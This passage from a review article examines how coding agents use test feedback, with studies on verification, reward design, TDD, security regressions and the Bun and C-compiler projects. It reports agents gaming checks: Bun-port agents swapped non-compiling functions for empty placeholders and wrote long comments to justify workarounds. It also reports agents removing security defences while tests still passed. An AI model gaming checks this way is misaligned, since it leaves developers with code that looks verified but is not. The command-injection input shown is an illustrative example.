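This check catches tests that are irrelevant to the bug, but not tests that expect the wrong result. The mistaken test for the year 2000 fails on the original function, which returns True, and passes after the agent excludes all century years. The patch would score at least 1.0 and the search would end. Even an existing test for 2000 would not stop the patch from being accepted, because the scoring treats a failure in the existing tests as an older problem and lowers the score only to 1.0. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the check shows only that the patch changed the behaviour the reproduction measures.

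They compared the search with several simpler procedures on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. A step is one interaction between the agent and its harness.

| Procedure | Issues resolved | Total steps | Steps per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 | 219 |
| Self-verification | 36.8% | 189,371 | 1,029 |
| Blind retry | 42.6% | 139,632 | 656 |
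| Eight samples | 46.8% | 275,943 | 1,179 |
| Differential verification | 52.8% | 132,697 | 503 |

In self-verification, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times, with instructions to assume the patch was wrong and try to break it. Between 78% and 85% of these audits changed no code. The procedure took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and resolved five fewer issues.

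The table does not compare the procedures on equal budgets. Differential verification averaged about three attempts per issue and stopped early on about 102 issues, while the eight-sample procedure always made eight attempts. Differential verification did better with about half the steps, but steps do not measure tokens or the time spent running tests, and running each reproduction twice adds to that time.

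The search also differs from the others in how it chooses where to edit, but a further experiment isolated the effect of the second run, on the unpatched code. Without that run, the search resolved 47.4% of issues, 5.4 percentage points lower than with it. Removing the checks on existing tests and changed lines lowered the rate by only 0.6 points. The researchers had studied failures on the same 500 issues while developing their methods, so the gain may be smaller on other code.

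### Rewarding tests that reject wrong patches

Differential verification does not change how well the model writes tests. Mohsin and colleagues also tried to improve this ability through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes both a patch and a test for each training issue.

To find out whether a test can detect mistakes, the harness needs patches that it knows are wrong. It makes small changes to the model's own patch, such as altering a boundary or a value, and has Claude Opus 4.8 write subtler variants. It keeps the variants that fail the benchmark's tests and adds failed patches from other attempts at the same issue. The model's test then earns credit for each wrong patch it rejects. Only a failed assertion counts, so a test that simply crashes on everything earns nothing. The reward is:

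```
reward = 3.0 × C + 1.0 × V + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × P

C = 1 if the patch is correct, otherwise 0
V = share of wrong patches the test rejects
    + 0.5 if it rejects all of them
    − 0.5 if it accepts the model's own patch and that patch is wrong
    − 0.25 if it rejects the model's own patch and that patch is correct
E = score from 0 to 1 for where the model made its edit
P = score from 0 to 1 for reproducing the bug first
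```

V ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so a wrong patch earns at most 2.1 in total and a correct one earns at least 2.5. The model therefore always earns more by repairing the program than by writing a good test for a bad patch. Another rule divides the credit for each rejected patch among the assertions that caught it, which favours assertions that find different mistakes.

The researchers trained on 230 of the SWE-bench Verified issues and evaluated on the other 270. After a first stage of training, in which the model imitated recorded repairs, 26.8% of the patches that passed the model's tests were correct. Reinforcement learning raised this share, called verifier precision, to 41.7%. The median number of assertions in a test rose from 0 to 11. When the researchers rewarded only correct patches, precision reached just 28.5%, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the tests.

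At a precision of 41.7%, more than half of the accepted patches were still wrong. The trained model's tests accepted 80% of correct patches and 12.6% of wrong ones. If the precision figure comes from the same collection, only about one patch in ten was correct to begin with, which partly explains the low precision, since even a fairly selective test would then accept many wrong patches. The tests also rejected 91% of artificial mistakes of a familiar kind but only 74% of real wrong patches from other systems.

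Reinforcement learning raised the share of issues the model resolved at its first attempt from 35.2% to 43.0%. Better tests contributed to this gain. In a separate comparison, the original model still wrote the patches, and replacing only its verifier with the trained one raised its success rate from 31.9% to 36.5%.

### Tests written without sight of the patch

ExecCritic, the system that Tao and colleagues built, divides the work between two agents so that the repair cannot influence the test.

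1. The test agent reads the issue and the original code and writes a test. It never sees a patch.
2. The harness runs the test on the original code, where it must run properly and fail. The test agent has up to five attempts to produce such a test. If it succeeds, the harness freezes the test.
3. The repair agent writes a first patch from the issue, and the harness runs the frozen test on it. If the test agent produced no usable test, this first patch is the final one.
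4. After a failure, the repair agent receives the output but not the test's source code. It can revise its patch up to five times, or submit it unchanged if the test itself seems wrong.
5. When the test passes, the harness submits the patch.

One issue from Django, a framework for building websites, shows the intended effect. The first patch was supposed to reject an argument of the wrong type, but it checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list got through. The test agent had written a test with an empty list. The test failed, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

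The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the tests. The next table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, except where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tests. "Valid" tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix. The last two columns are averages of three runs.

| Source of the test | Issues with a valid test | Resolved by the original repair agent | Resolved by the trained repair agent |
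|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen test agent | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen test agent | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the original Qwen agent lowered both repair agents' scores by almost four points. The harness requires a test to fail on the original code, but a test with a wrong expectation can also fail there. The repair agent may then change a good patch to satisfy that test. Once the test is frozen, it stays wrong for every later revision.

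With both agents trained, ExecCritic resolved 72.6% of issues, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent did without a test. Training the repair agent accounts for 7.1 of those points and the tests for the other 4.3. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the full system also used more computation. In the 120 runs that went on to revision, the repair agent took an average of 13 extra turns, and writing the tests required further computation.

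These comparisons vary who wrote the test but not whether the writer had seen the patch, so they do not measure the effect of the separation itself. Two agents based on the same model may still misread an issue in the same way. The researchers say the agents are independent in their contexts and permissions, but not statistically.

Stronger models benefited too, but not on every benchmark. With tests it had generated itself, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback from Pro's hidden tests raised the Pro score to 73.4%, so the model was able to make use of better feedback. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of a Pro task, which averages 14 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 3 for a Verified task.

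*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger difference in success rates between human-written and generated tests. In this system, one agent proposes a patch, others use a debugger to investigate each failing test, and the first agent uses their reports to try again. No agent may change the tests during the repair. On SWE-bench Verified, the system resolved 94.3% of issues when given the benchmark's human-written tests and 68.0% when it had to write its own. The 94.3% figure is not comparable with ordinary benchmark scores because those tests are normally hidden from the agent.

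When every generated test was valid, the success rate was 93.3%. Han and colleagues conclude that writing the tests is now harder for such systems than making them pass. The comparison probably overstates this, because issues for which a model can write a valid test may also be easier to fix. Still, it is consistent with ExecCritic's results, which also suggest that test quality matters a lot.

### Test-driven development by agents

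In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small failing test, adds just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and repeats. Han and colleagues cite a 2008 study of four teams at IBM and Microsoft, in which this practice reduced defect density by up to 90% and lengthened development by up to 35%. Many developers now tell agents to work the same way.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on martinfowler.com from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small experiment on whether test-driven development helps when no person reviews the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new programs for three business-logic tasks, sometimes with instructions to use test-driven development and sometimes without. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs and their tests without knowing how Sonnet had produced them.

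The experiment found no clear benefit from test-driven development. A program written that way came first in only one of the five batches, and the other program written from the same instructions came last in that batch. Mutation scores, which measure how many deliberately inserted bugs a test suite catches, did not differ meaningfully between the two groups. Test-driven development used between 3 and 8.5 times as many tokens on average, depending on the task. The cost probably rose by less, because many of these were cheaper cached tokens.

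Some tests had the shared errors described earlier. One program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and a test required this wrong total. In other cases, the program checked its own report by re-running the code that had produced it, so a mistake in that code would appear on both sides of the comparison.

The article suggests that agents without these instructions did slightly better because they designed the whole program first. Agents that worked test by test tended to keep the structure the first test led to, and left out behaviour they had not written a test for. The article also argues that watching a new test fail means less when the agent wrote the test itself, because nobody else checks why it failed.

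The sample is too small to settle the question, as the article says. Three of the five batches reused the same two programs written without test-driven development, so there were only six such programs. The rankings also depend on a single model, which judged quality by criteria it mostly chose itself.

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports a clearer benefit on 20 web applications, where an agent develops each application using feedback from tests. In one configuration, test-driven development raised accuracy from 67.8% to 84.6% when the system worked incrementally, and to 83.3% when it worked on the whole project. The method did not consistently help Qwen3.5 when it both wrote the application and interpreted the test failures. Its wrong and repetitive verdicts led the developing agent to make unnecessary repairs. Working tests began to alternate between passing and failing, and the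 feedback budget ran out before the agent reached the real defects.

The two studies do not directly conflict. The Thoughtworks experiment changed the instructions to a single agent, while *From Runnable to Shippable* organised several agents around the tests and judged complete web applications.

### Asking an agent for more tests or fewer

Chen and colleagues studied the effect of instructions on a much larger scale. They asked two models that could have tested more to write at least one new test file per issue, and told two that tested heavily not to write any. They then compared 2,000 new runs with the same models' original runs on the same issues.

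| Model | New instruction | Resolved before, of 500 | Resolved after, of 500 | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of resolved issues was statistically significant, but both models that stopped writing tests used many fewer tokens. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved.

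However, agent-written tests may still be useful. Both models solved slightly fewer issues when told not to write tests, and the 95% confidence intervals allow for losses of up to 6.4 points for Kimi and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Each model attempted each issue only once per instruction. Agents told not to write tests could still run the project's existing tests and their own short checks. Chen and colleagues caution that the two approaches may not be equally effective.

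*REAgent* reports that generated tests substantially improved its results, even though more than half of the tests were incorrect. The systems that gained most from generated tests were Mohsin and colleagues' search, which used the test results to decide where to look next, and ExecCritic, which made the repair agent respond to a test it could not change. Chen and colleagues' agents instead decided for themselves what a result meant, often from printed values. This difference could explain why more testing helped in some studies and not in others, though no study has compared the two approaches directly.

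Data from real projects is also hard to interpret. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares the tests in pull requests made with and without agents, and warns that projects differ in how much they use agents. Pooling the projects can hide or reverse the real difference. For example, if agents are most common in projects that require tests for every change, pull requests made with agents will contain more tests overall, even if those made without agents in the same projects contain just as many.

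## Security and maintainability, which tests seldom check

Most tests, whether people or agents write them, check that a program does what its users want. They seldom check whether an attacker can misuse it or whether developers can safely change it later. An agent that iterates on test results therefore usually gets no warning when an edit makes the program less secure or harder to maintain.

### Intended and unintended uses

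Functional tests check that intended uses work, but security requires that unintended uses fail. Suppose a user types a folder name into a website, which puts the name in a shell command that lists the folder's files. A test enters `reports` and checks the resulting list. An attacker could enter `reports; rm -r .`, where the semicolon starts a second command that deletes files. The test passes whether or not the website blocks this attack, known as command injection. A developer could add a test for that input, but attackers can insert commands in many other ways, and bug reports and feature requests rarely mention them.

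*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix an unsafe shell call. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the call. The available tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

The researchers collected 1,030 outputs from seven agent systems working on 150 security tasks. Automated security checks flagged 252 outputs that had passed the functional checks, and manual review confirmed that 170 of them were insecure. In 82 of these, the agent had left out a necessary defence. In 36, it had written a defence that an attacker could get around, such as comparing file paths as plain text to keep users inside a permitted folder. In the other 52, it had introduced a new vulnerability.

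Systems with several agents produced 115 of the insecure outputs, and a reviewing agent had let the flaw through in 87 of those. In one case the reviewer checked that the code did everything the task asked for, but not how it handled file paths.

The 170 cases do not show how often AI-written code is insecure in general, because the researchers chose tasks to find varied failures. All seven systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards. Only some used test feedback, and the study does not compare the same system with and without it. The results therefore show that functional checks miss vulnerabilities in AI-written code, but they do not show that the loop causes them.

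### Stopping a crash without removing the flaw

Tools for repairing vulnerabilities usually add a security check to the loop. They start from a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw, often by crashing the program. The loop ends when that input no longer causes a crash and the functional tests pass. Xu and colleagues used this criterion when they compared patching systems.

Tests can miss a flaw like one in libsndfile, a library for reading audio files. One of its formats stores sound in blocks, and each file specifies the block size. Each block starts with a header, and the decoder reads the rest in groups of 4 bytes per channel. In a stereo file, the header and each group take 8 bytes. A block of 1,024 bytes leaves 1,016 after the header, which is exactly 127 groups. A block of 1,028 bytes leaves 1,020, or 127 and a half groups, so the decoder runs past the end of the block.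 An attacker can create a file with such a mismatch to make the program write outside its memory buffer.

When a malformed file crashes a program, an agent can stop the crash by checking the position before each write. But the program then still accepts the file and may decode it incorrectly without reporting an error. A better repair rejects any file whose block size does not fit the format. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) compares these two repairs, the first made by OpenAI's Codex and the second by the researchers' own tool, Kumushi. Codex had worked out the better check but dropped most of it after reading more of the surrounding code.

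An audit in *CodeMechanic* (2026) found that many accepted patches do less than the developers' own. PatchAgent is an agent that repairs vulnerabilities from crash reports. Of its 23 patches that the auditors did not consider incorrect, only 5 were equivalent to the developers' repairs. For another tool, San2Patch, it was 4 of 17. Some of the remaining patches stopped the reported crash but left related problems that the developers had fixed, or risked processing malformed input incorrectly.

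### Where PatchAgent failed

Wang and colleagues first studied why repair agents miss root causes. They ran PatchAgent ten times on each bug and selected 24 that it never fixed. They treated the location of the developers' patch as the correct place for the repair.

For nine of the 24 bugs, PatchAgent never found or examined the correct line. For another nine, it looked at the correct line but edited something else, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant code filling its context. For the other six, it kept working on the correct line, but its patches did not compile or did not stop the crash. In 15 of the 24 cases, then, PatchAgent found the correct line but still failed to fix the bug, as often happened with ordinary bugs.

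The developers' patch does not always reveal the root cause. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that even developers who know a project well often fix only the symptom.

### How Kumushi looks for the root cause

Kumushi first fuzzes the crashing input, changing it at random for up to 12 hours and keeping the variants that still crash the program. Different variants can reach the same flaw by different routes, so the functions they run may include the source of the flaw as well as the place where the program crashes. To these, Kumushi adds functions named in the crash report and others that call them, are called by them or use the same variables.

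It then ranks the functions by how much evidence connects them to the crash. Related pieces of evidence belong to one family, so that Kumushi does not count the same fact several times:

```
s_f   = min(c_f, strongest item + α × sum of the other items)
score = 1 − (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × …

s_f = support from evidence family f
c_f = the most that family f can contribute
α   = discount for overlapping evidence
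```

In the researchers' example, a program uses memory it has already released. One function appears in the crash trace, which scores 0.85. It also appears in the records of where the program released the memory (0.90) and reserved it (0.65). With α at 0.25, the memory evidence adds up to 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65, or about 1.06, which is capped at 0.95. The function's final score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.9925. With only the crash trace it would score 0.85, and with only memory evidence it could score at most 0.95. The ranking therefore favours functions supported by more than one kind of evidence.

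A language model receives the crash report and the source code of the top 20 functions. It can explore the project and edit the code for up to 150 turns. After each edit, Kumushi compiles the program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's tests. It returns any failure to the model and stops at the first patch that passes. Kumushi is therefore also a test-feedback loop, but it starts with more information about the cause of the crash.

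### What passing patches left unrepaired

The researchers compared four tools, all running GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities in 30 C and C++ projects. They fuzzed the patched programs for another 12 hours to see whether a variant of the original input could still crash them. For Codex and Kumushi, security researchers then judged whether each surviving patch fixed the root cause or only a symptom. Three people rated each patch without knowing which tool had written it.

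| Tool | No acceptable patch | Passed the original checks but crashed on a variant | Passed all automated checks | Of these, judged to fix the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 24 | 26 | 128 | not rated |
| LoopRepair | 173 | 1 | 4 | not rated |
| Codex | 4 | 21 | 153 | 119 |
| Kumushi | 3 | 23 | 152 | 129 |

Codex produced 174 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests. Of these, 21 crashed on a variant and another 34 fixed only a symptom, a combined total of about 32%. The figure for Kumushi was about 26%. Some of the crashes may have come from unrelated bugs that fuzzing happened to find. Even so, both tools often met the usual stopping rule without fully repairing the vulnerability.

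Kumushi's higher share of root-cause fixes was not statistically significant. But when the raters compared the two tools' patches for the same 144 bugs, they preferred Kumushi's for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and rated the rest equal (p = 0.0065). Kumushi cost more, averaging $4.02 per bug compared with $0.86 for Codex, and made more unrelated edits. Its prompt also included advice on writing good fixes, which Codex did not receive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ranking.

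General coding agents can diagnose some flaws that a fixed analysis misses, as a bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, shows. The compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had set the target of a jump. The jump then landed in the middle of the new instruction, and the program later crashed in a distant function. Working from the crash, Kumushi found no connection to the compiler and only added a check where the program crashed. Codex wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, noticed the one-byte error and repaired the compiler.

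### Vulnerabilities added by repeated revision

Repeated revision can also add vulnerabilities to secure code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which scanning tools and experts had found no vulnerabilities. They had GPT-4o revise each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 revised versions. One of the least specific prompts was "Please improve this code to make it better."

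| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Greater efficiency | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Shukla and colleagues found that the average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. They also report a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original programs had none, so this increase must be measured from a later round.

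In each round, the model received its previous code and a new request to improve it, whether or not anything was wrong. The process used no tests to guide the revisions, so the experiment measures repeated AI revision rather than the test-feedback loop. The programs' growth may explain part of the result, since vulnerabilities increased along with the code's complexity and new features create new places for mistakes.

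Ordinary tests would probably have missed some of the damage. For example, when asked to make one program more efficient, GPT-4o removed the checks that kept the program within its memory limits. Tests with inputs of normal size would still have passed.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 24 small Python and Java programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences of ten revisions ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to a scanning tool. For three other models, the researchers counted only serious vulnerabilities, and the share of sequences that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-4o figure includes minor vulnerabilities, so it is not comparable with the other three.

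In a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of tests, GPT-5-Nano revised programs under different rules for accepting its changes. The table shows the percentage of revision sequences that ended with more problems than they started with. The hidden weaknesses, such as missing input checks, are those Claude Opus 4.5 identified when it reviewed the code.

| Rule for accepting a revision | More serious vulnerabilities, by scanner | More hidden weaknesses, by model review |
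|---|---|---|
| Accept every revision | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| The tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| The scanner must find no new vulnerabilities | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both of the above | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

Requiring the tests to pass made almost no difference to the vulnerabilities the scanner found. It may have increased the hidden weaknesses, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 96 sequences per rule. If that is the right number, 22 sequences got worse with the tests and 12 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Using both the tests and the scanner gave the same result as using neither, which would be odd if each did harm.

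The scanner missed changes that removed a defence without adding a familiar pattern of insecure code. For example, when asked to simplify one program, the model deleted the function that checked user input before it reached a database. The full system identifies such functions in advance and rejects edits that remove them.

This experiment tested the effect of accepting only revisions that pass the tests, but the revisions came from requests to improve the code. In the usual test-feedback loop, a failing test prompts the revision. None of these studies compares how many vulnerabilities the same agent introduces with and without test results.

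### How local fixes accumulate

Code can also become harder to maintain even when every test passes. Suppose a program sometimes saves a customer record without a date. A test of the monthly report crashes on such a record, so the agent makes the report use today's date instead. Later a test of the export function crashes, so the agent makes the function skip records without a date. Both tests now pass, but the customer appears in the report and not in the export. The program still saves incomplete records, so every new function that reads them needs its own special case.

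A better fix would prevent the program from saving a record without a date. Programmers call a rule that always holds, such as "every record has a date", an invariant. Enforcing it in one place removes the need for checks elsewhere. But a loop that receives one failing test at a time can stop after the smaller repair, because that is enough to pass the test.

Ronacher reports seeing this pattern in practice. In his June 2026 essay, he describes the code that current models write without close attention as "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". He complains of duplicated code, poor abstractions and fallbacks for errors that can no longer happen. He argues that loops make the problem worse because each pass can add another small defence, so the program seems more robust but becomes harder to understand.

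Ronacher thinks long unattended sessions now produce worse code than more closely supervised work did the previous autumn. He also worries that teams will come to depend on models to explain and maintain code that no person understands. He has had little success with loops for code he cares about, but has found them useful for translating a library into another language and for performance experiments. He thinks loops work best when the code does not need to last or the task is a mechanical translation.

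His essay is one experienced developer's account, and he acknowledges that it partly reflects his taste. It is consistent with METR's finding that maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests because their quality was poor, but neither source compares code written with and without test feedback.

### Code quality when agents extend their own work

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes as agents build on it. It contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds other languages, more complex searches and automatic corrections in later stages. At each stage, the agent starts a new session with only the new requirements and its own earlier code.

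The researchers measured verbosity and structural erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions:

```
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
          / mass of all functions
```

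Complexity here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each added branch. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and three with a complexity of 4, all 25 lines long. The complex function has a mass of 60 and the other three have a combined mass of 60, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature to the complex function, raising its complexity to 16 and its length to 36 lines, erosion rises to about 62%. Putting the feature in a separate 11-line function with a complexity of 4 would instead lower erosion to about 45%.

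Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven command options with nearly identical blocks of code instead of one shared function.

The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough because the agents wrote small new programs in a few large steps, while the human projects were often mature and changed through ordinary commits.

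Agents passed the tests for the main features in 64.6% of stages at the start and 35.5% at the end, while the average cost per stage more than doubled. Poor structure may have contributed, but the programs also had more requirements by then, so the study does not establish how much harm the erosion caused.

The agents in *SlopCodeBench* never saw the benchmark's tests or their results, yet the quality of their code declined as they repeatedly extended it. The paper does not show whether a visible test suite would slow the decline or speed it up.

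The researchers asked three models for better code, using a prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the number of stages in which it passed every test also fell, from 29 to 18 of 196. For most models, the prompt produced cleaner code at the start but did not stop the decline in later stages.

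## Conditions and safeguards that make the loop more reliable

In two large projects in 2026, agents working in a test-feedback loop completed far more work than most experiments involve. In one they translated a widely used program into another language, and in the other they wrote a compiler from scratch. Both projects had strong tests before the agents started, but still ended with faults that those tests missed.

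### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes tools for testing and packaging them. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes by either rejecting them or releasing the memory automatically.

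*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The project cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

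The main oracle was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript and check Bun's behaviour from outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On one Linux system, the suite made about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. The Rust compiler provided a second check, and reviewers could compare each new file with the old Zig code.

For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. None of the code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's shared test machines, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

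Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output. When they kept making the same mistake, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders and added long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours both habits stopped. Before merging the port, he checked that the tests were really running. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any of them.

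The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the code inside an `assert` always runs, but Rust removes a `debug_assert!` and any code inside it from the version users receive. One translated check contained a step that a feature needed, so the feature worked in development but broke for users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used at least 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. Neither the tests nor the reviewers had caught these mistakes.

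Rust's guarantees also don't cover the whole program. About 4% of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer remains responsible for some of the memory rules. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such places. Sumner expects the number to fall but not reach zero, because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries.

The port is in wide use. Sumner says Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code.

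### A C compiler written from scratch

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described an experiment in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler in Rust without internet access. He reported that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code, could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

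Each agent worked in an endless loop like Ralph. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the shell program that was running it.

The agents first checked their work against existing compiler test suites. These contain many independent tests, so each agent could work on a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Dividing the work this way failed with the Linux kernel, because compiling it is one large task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

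Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of the selected files with GCC and try again. Different agents could then find and fix bugs in different files. Like the cause chains described earlier, this method narrows down a fault by comparing runs that work with runs that fail.

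Carlini says the agents worked on the compiler without active human intervention, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as the product of continuous human supervision. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He watched for recurring mistakes and wrote tests to catch them. He also kept test output to a few lines. Because agents would otherwise spend hours running the full suite, he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests.

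Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added an automated check to block changes that damaged existing code. New features and bug fixes still broke working code when he tried to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses. The compiler could not build every project and relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those compiled by GCC with every optimisation turned off.

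Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools. Lattner called the result "a competent textbook implementation".

Other programmers found faults that the test suites had missed. Regehr (2026) cites a test that used Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs. Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. This kind of bug is serious because the program compiles without an error but then does the wrong thing.

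### What the two projects had in common

In both projects, the standard for correct behavior was outside the agents' control. Bun's old version and its test suite defined what the new version should do, and established test suites and GCC did the same for the compiler. The agents also had thousands of separate failures to work on, and an expert improved the process when it went wrong.

These are favourable conditions. A port is meant to leave behaviour unchanged, and C compilers have existed for decades, but most new features have no older program to compare with. Both accounts also come from employees of the company that sells the model, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. Neither account can show how often a similar project would succeed.

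### A large change without tests for the new behaviour

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change that had no such oracle. Abenhaïm develops and sells a coding agent that runs inside a code editor. Closing one of the agent's panels ended the AI request running in it. He wanted the request to continue, and the panel to show the request's full output when reopened. No existing test covered this behaviour, and much of the program relied on a panel staying open for as long as its request ran.

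Instead of a test suite, the agent used a specification it had written itself. In 14 separate sessions, it compared the specification with the program's source code and made about 85 corrections. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent wrote the code and fixed the errors found by the compiler and the unit tests. In 17 further sessions, it compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 more corrections. The process ended when the agent found nothing to correct in two sessions in a row.

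The final change affected 189 files in a program of about 718,000 lines, took three days and cost $2,430. Nobody reviewed the code. When Abenhaïm first ran the program, the feature worked as specified. The project's older tests showed no regressions, and he saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions.

The number of corrections did not fall steadily. The fifth check of the code found only 2 problems, but the next three found 7, 8 and 13. The fifteenth found 10, and the last two found none. If Abenhaïm had stopped after the fifth check, 62 of the 116 corrections would not have been made. One nearly clean review is therefore poor evidence that few problems remain, although nobody independently checked that every correction was necessary.

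This is much weaker evidence than a passing test suite. The agent wrote the specification and Abenhaïm only skimmed it, so a misunderstanding in it could have gone unnoticed in every later check. Even if the thirty bug-free sessions were typical, the true rate could still be almost one session in ten with a bug. Rare timing faults, a major risk of this change, could easily remain. Abenhaïm acknowledges that this is a single, self-reported case with no comparison, on code that nobody else can inspect.

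### What practitioners recommend

Willison, who sees coding agents as brute force tools, recommends loops for problems with a clear goal. He suggests having an agent try different database indexes to speed up a slow query, upgrade a project's outdated libraries, or shrink the package a program runs in. In each case, the agent can measure its progress while existing tests check that the program still behaves as before. The Bun port also fits this description, and on the day Sumner's account appeared, Willison called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

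Osmani quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying "My job is to write loops", because those loops now prompt Claude for him. Cherny made a similar remark to CNBC, according to The Indian Express. Goldman (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports that Cherny had not written code by hand for eight months. Cherny also said that Claude Code does its own security review. He has extensive experience, but he is promoting his own product, and none of these reports includes a count of the faults his loops leave behind.

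Kenny's first loops, described in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (2026), gave an agent a plan and let it work until the tests passed. This succeeded when the tests described the whole job but failed when the team was still finding out what a feature should do. Kenny writes that tests "only protect what we already know". For example, a new screen can look finished but save nothing.

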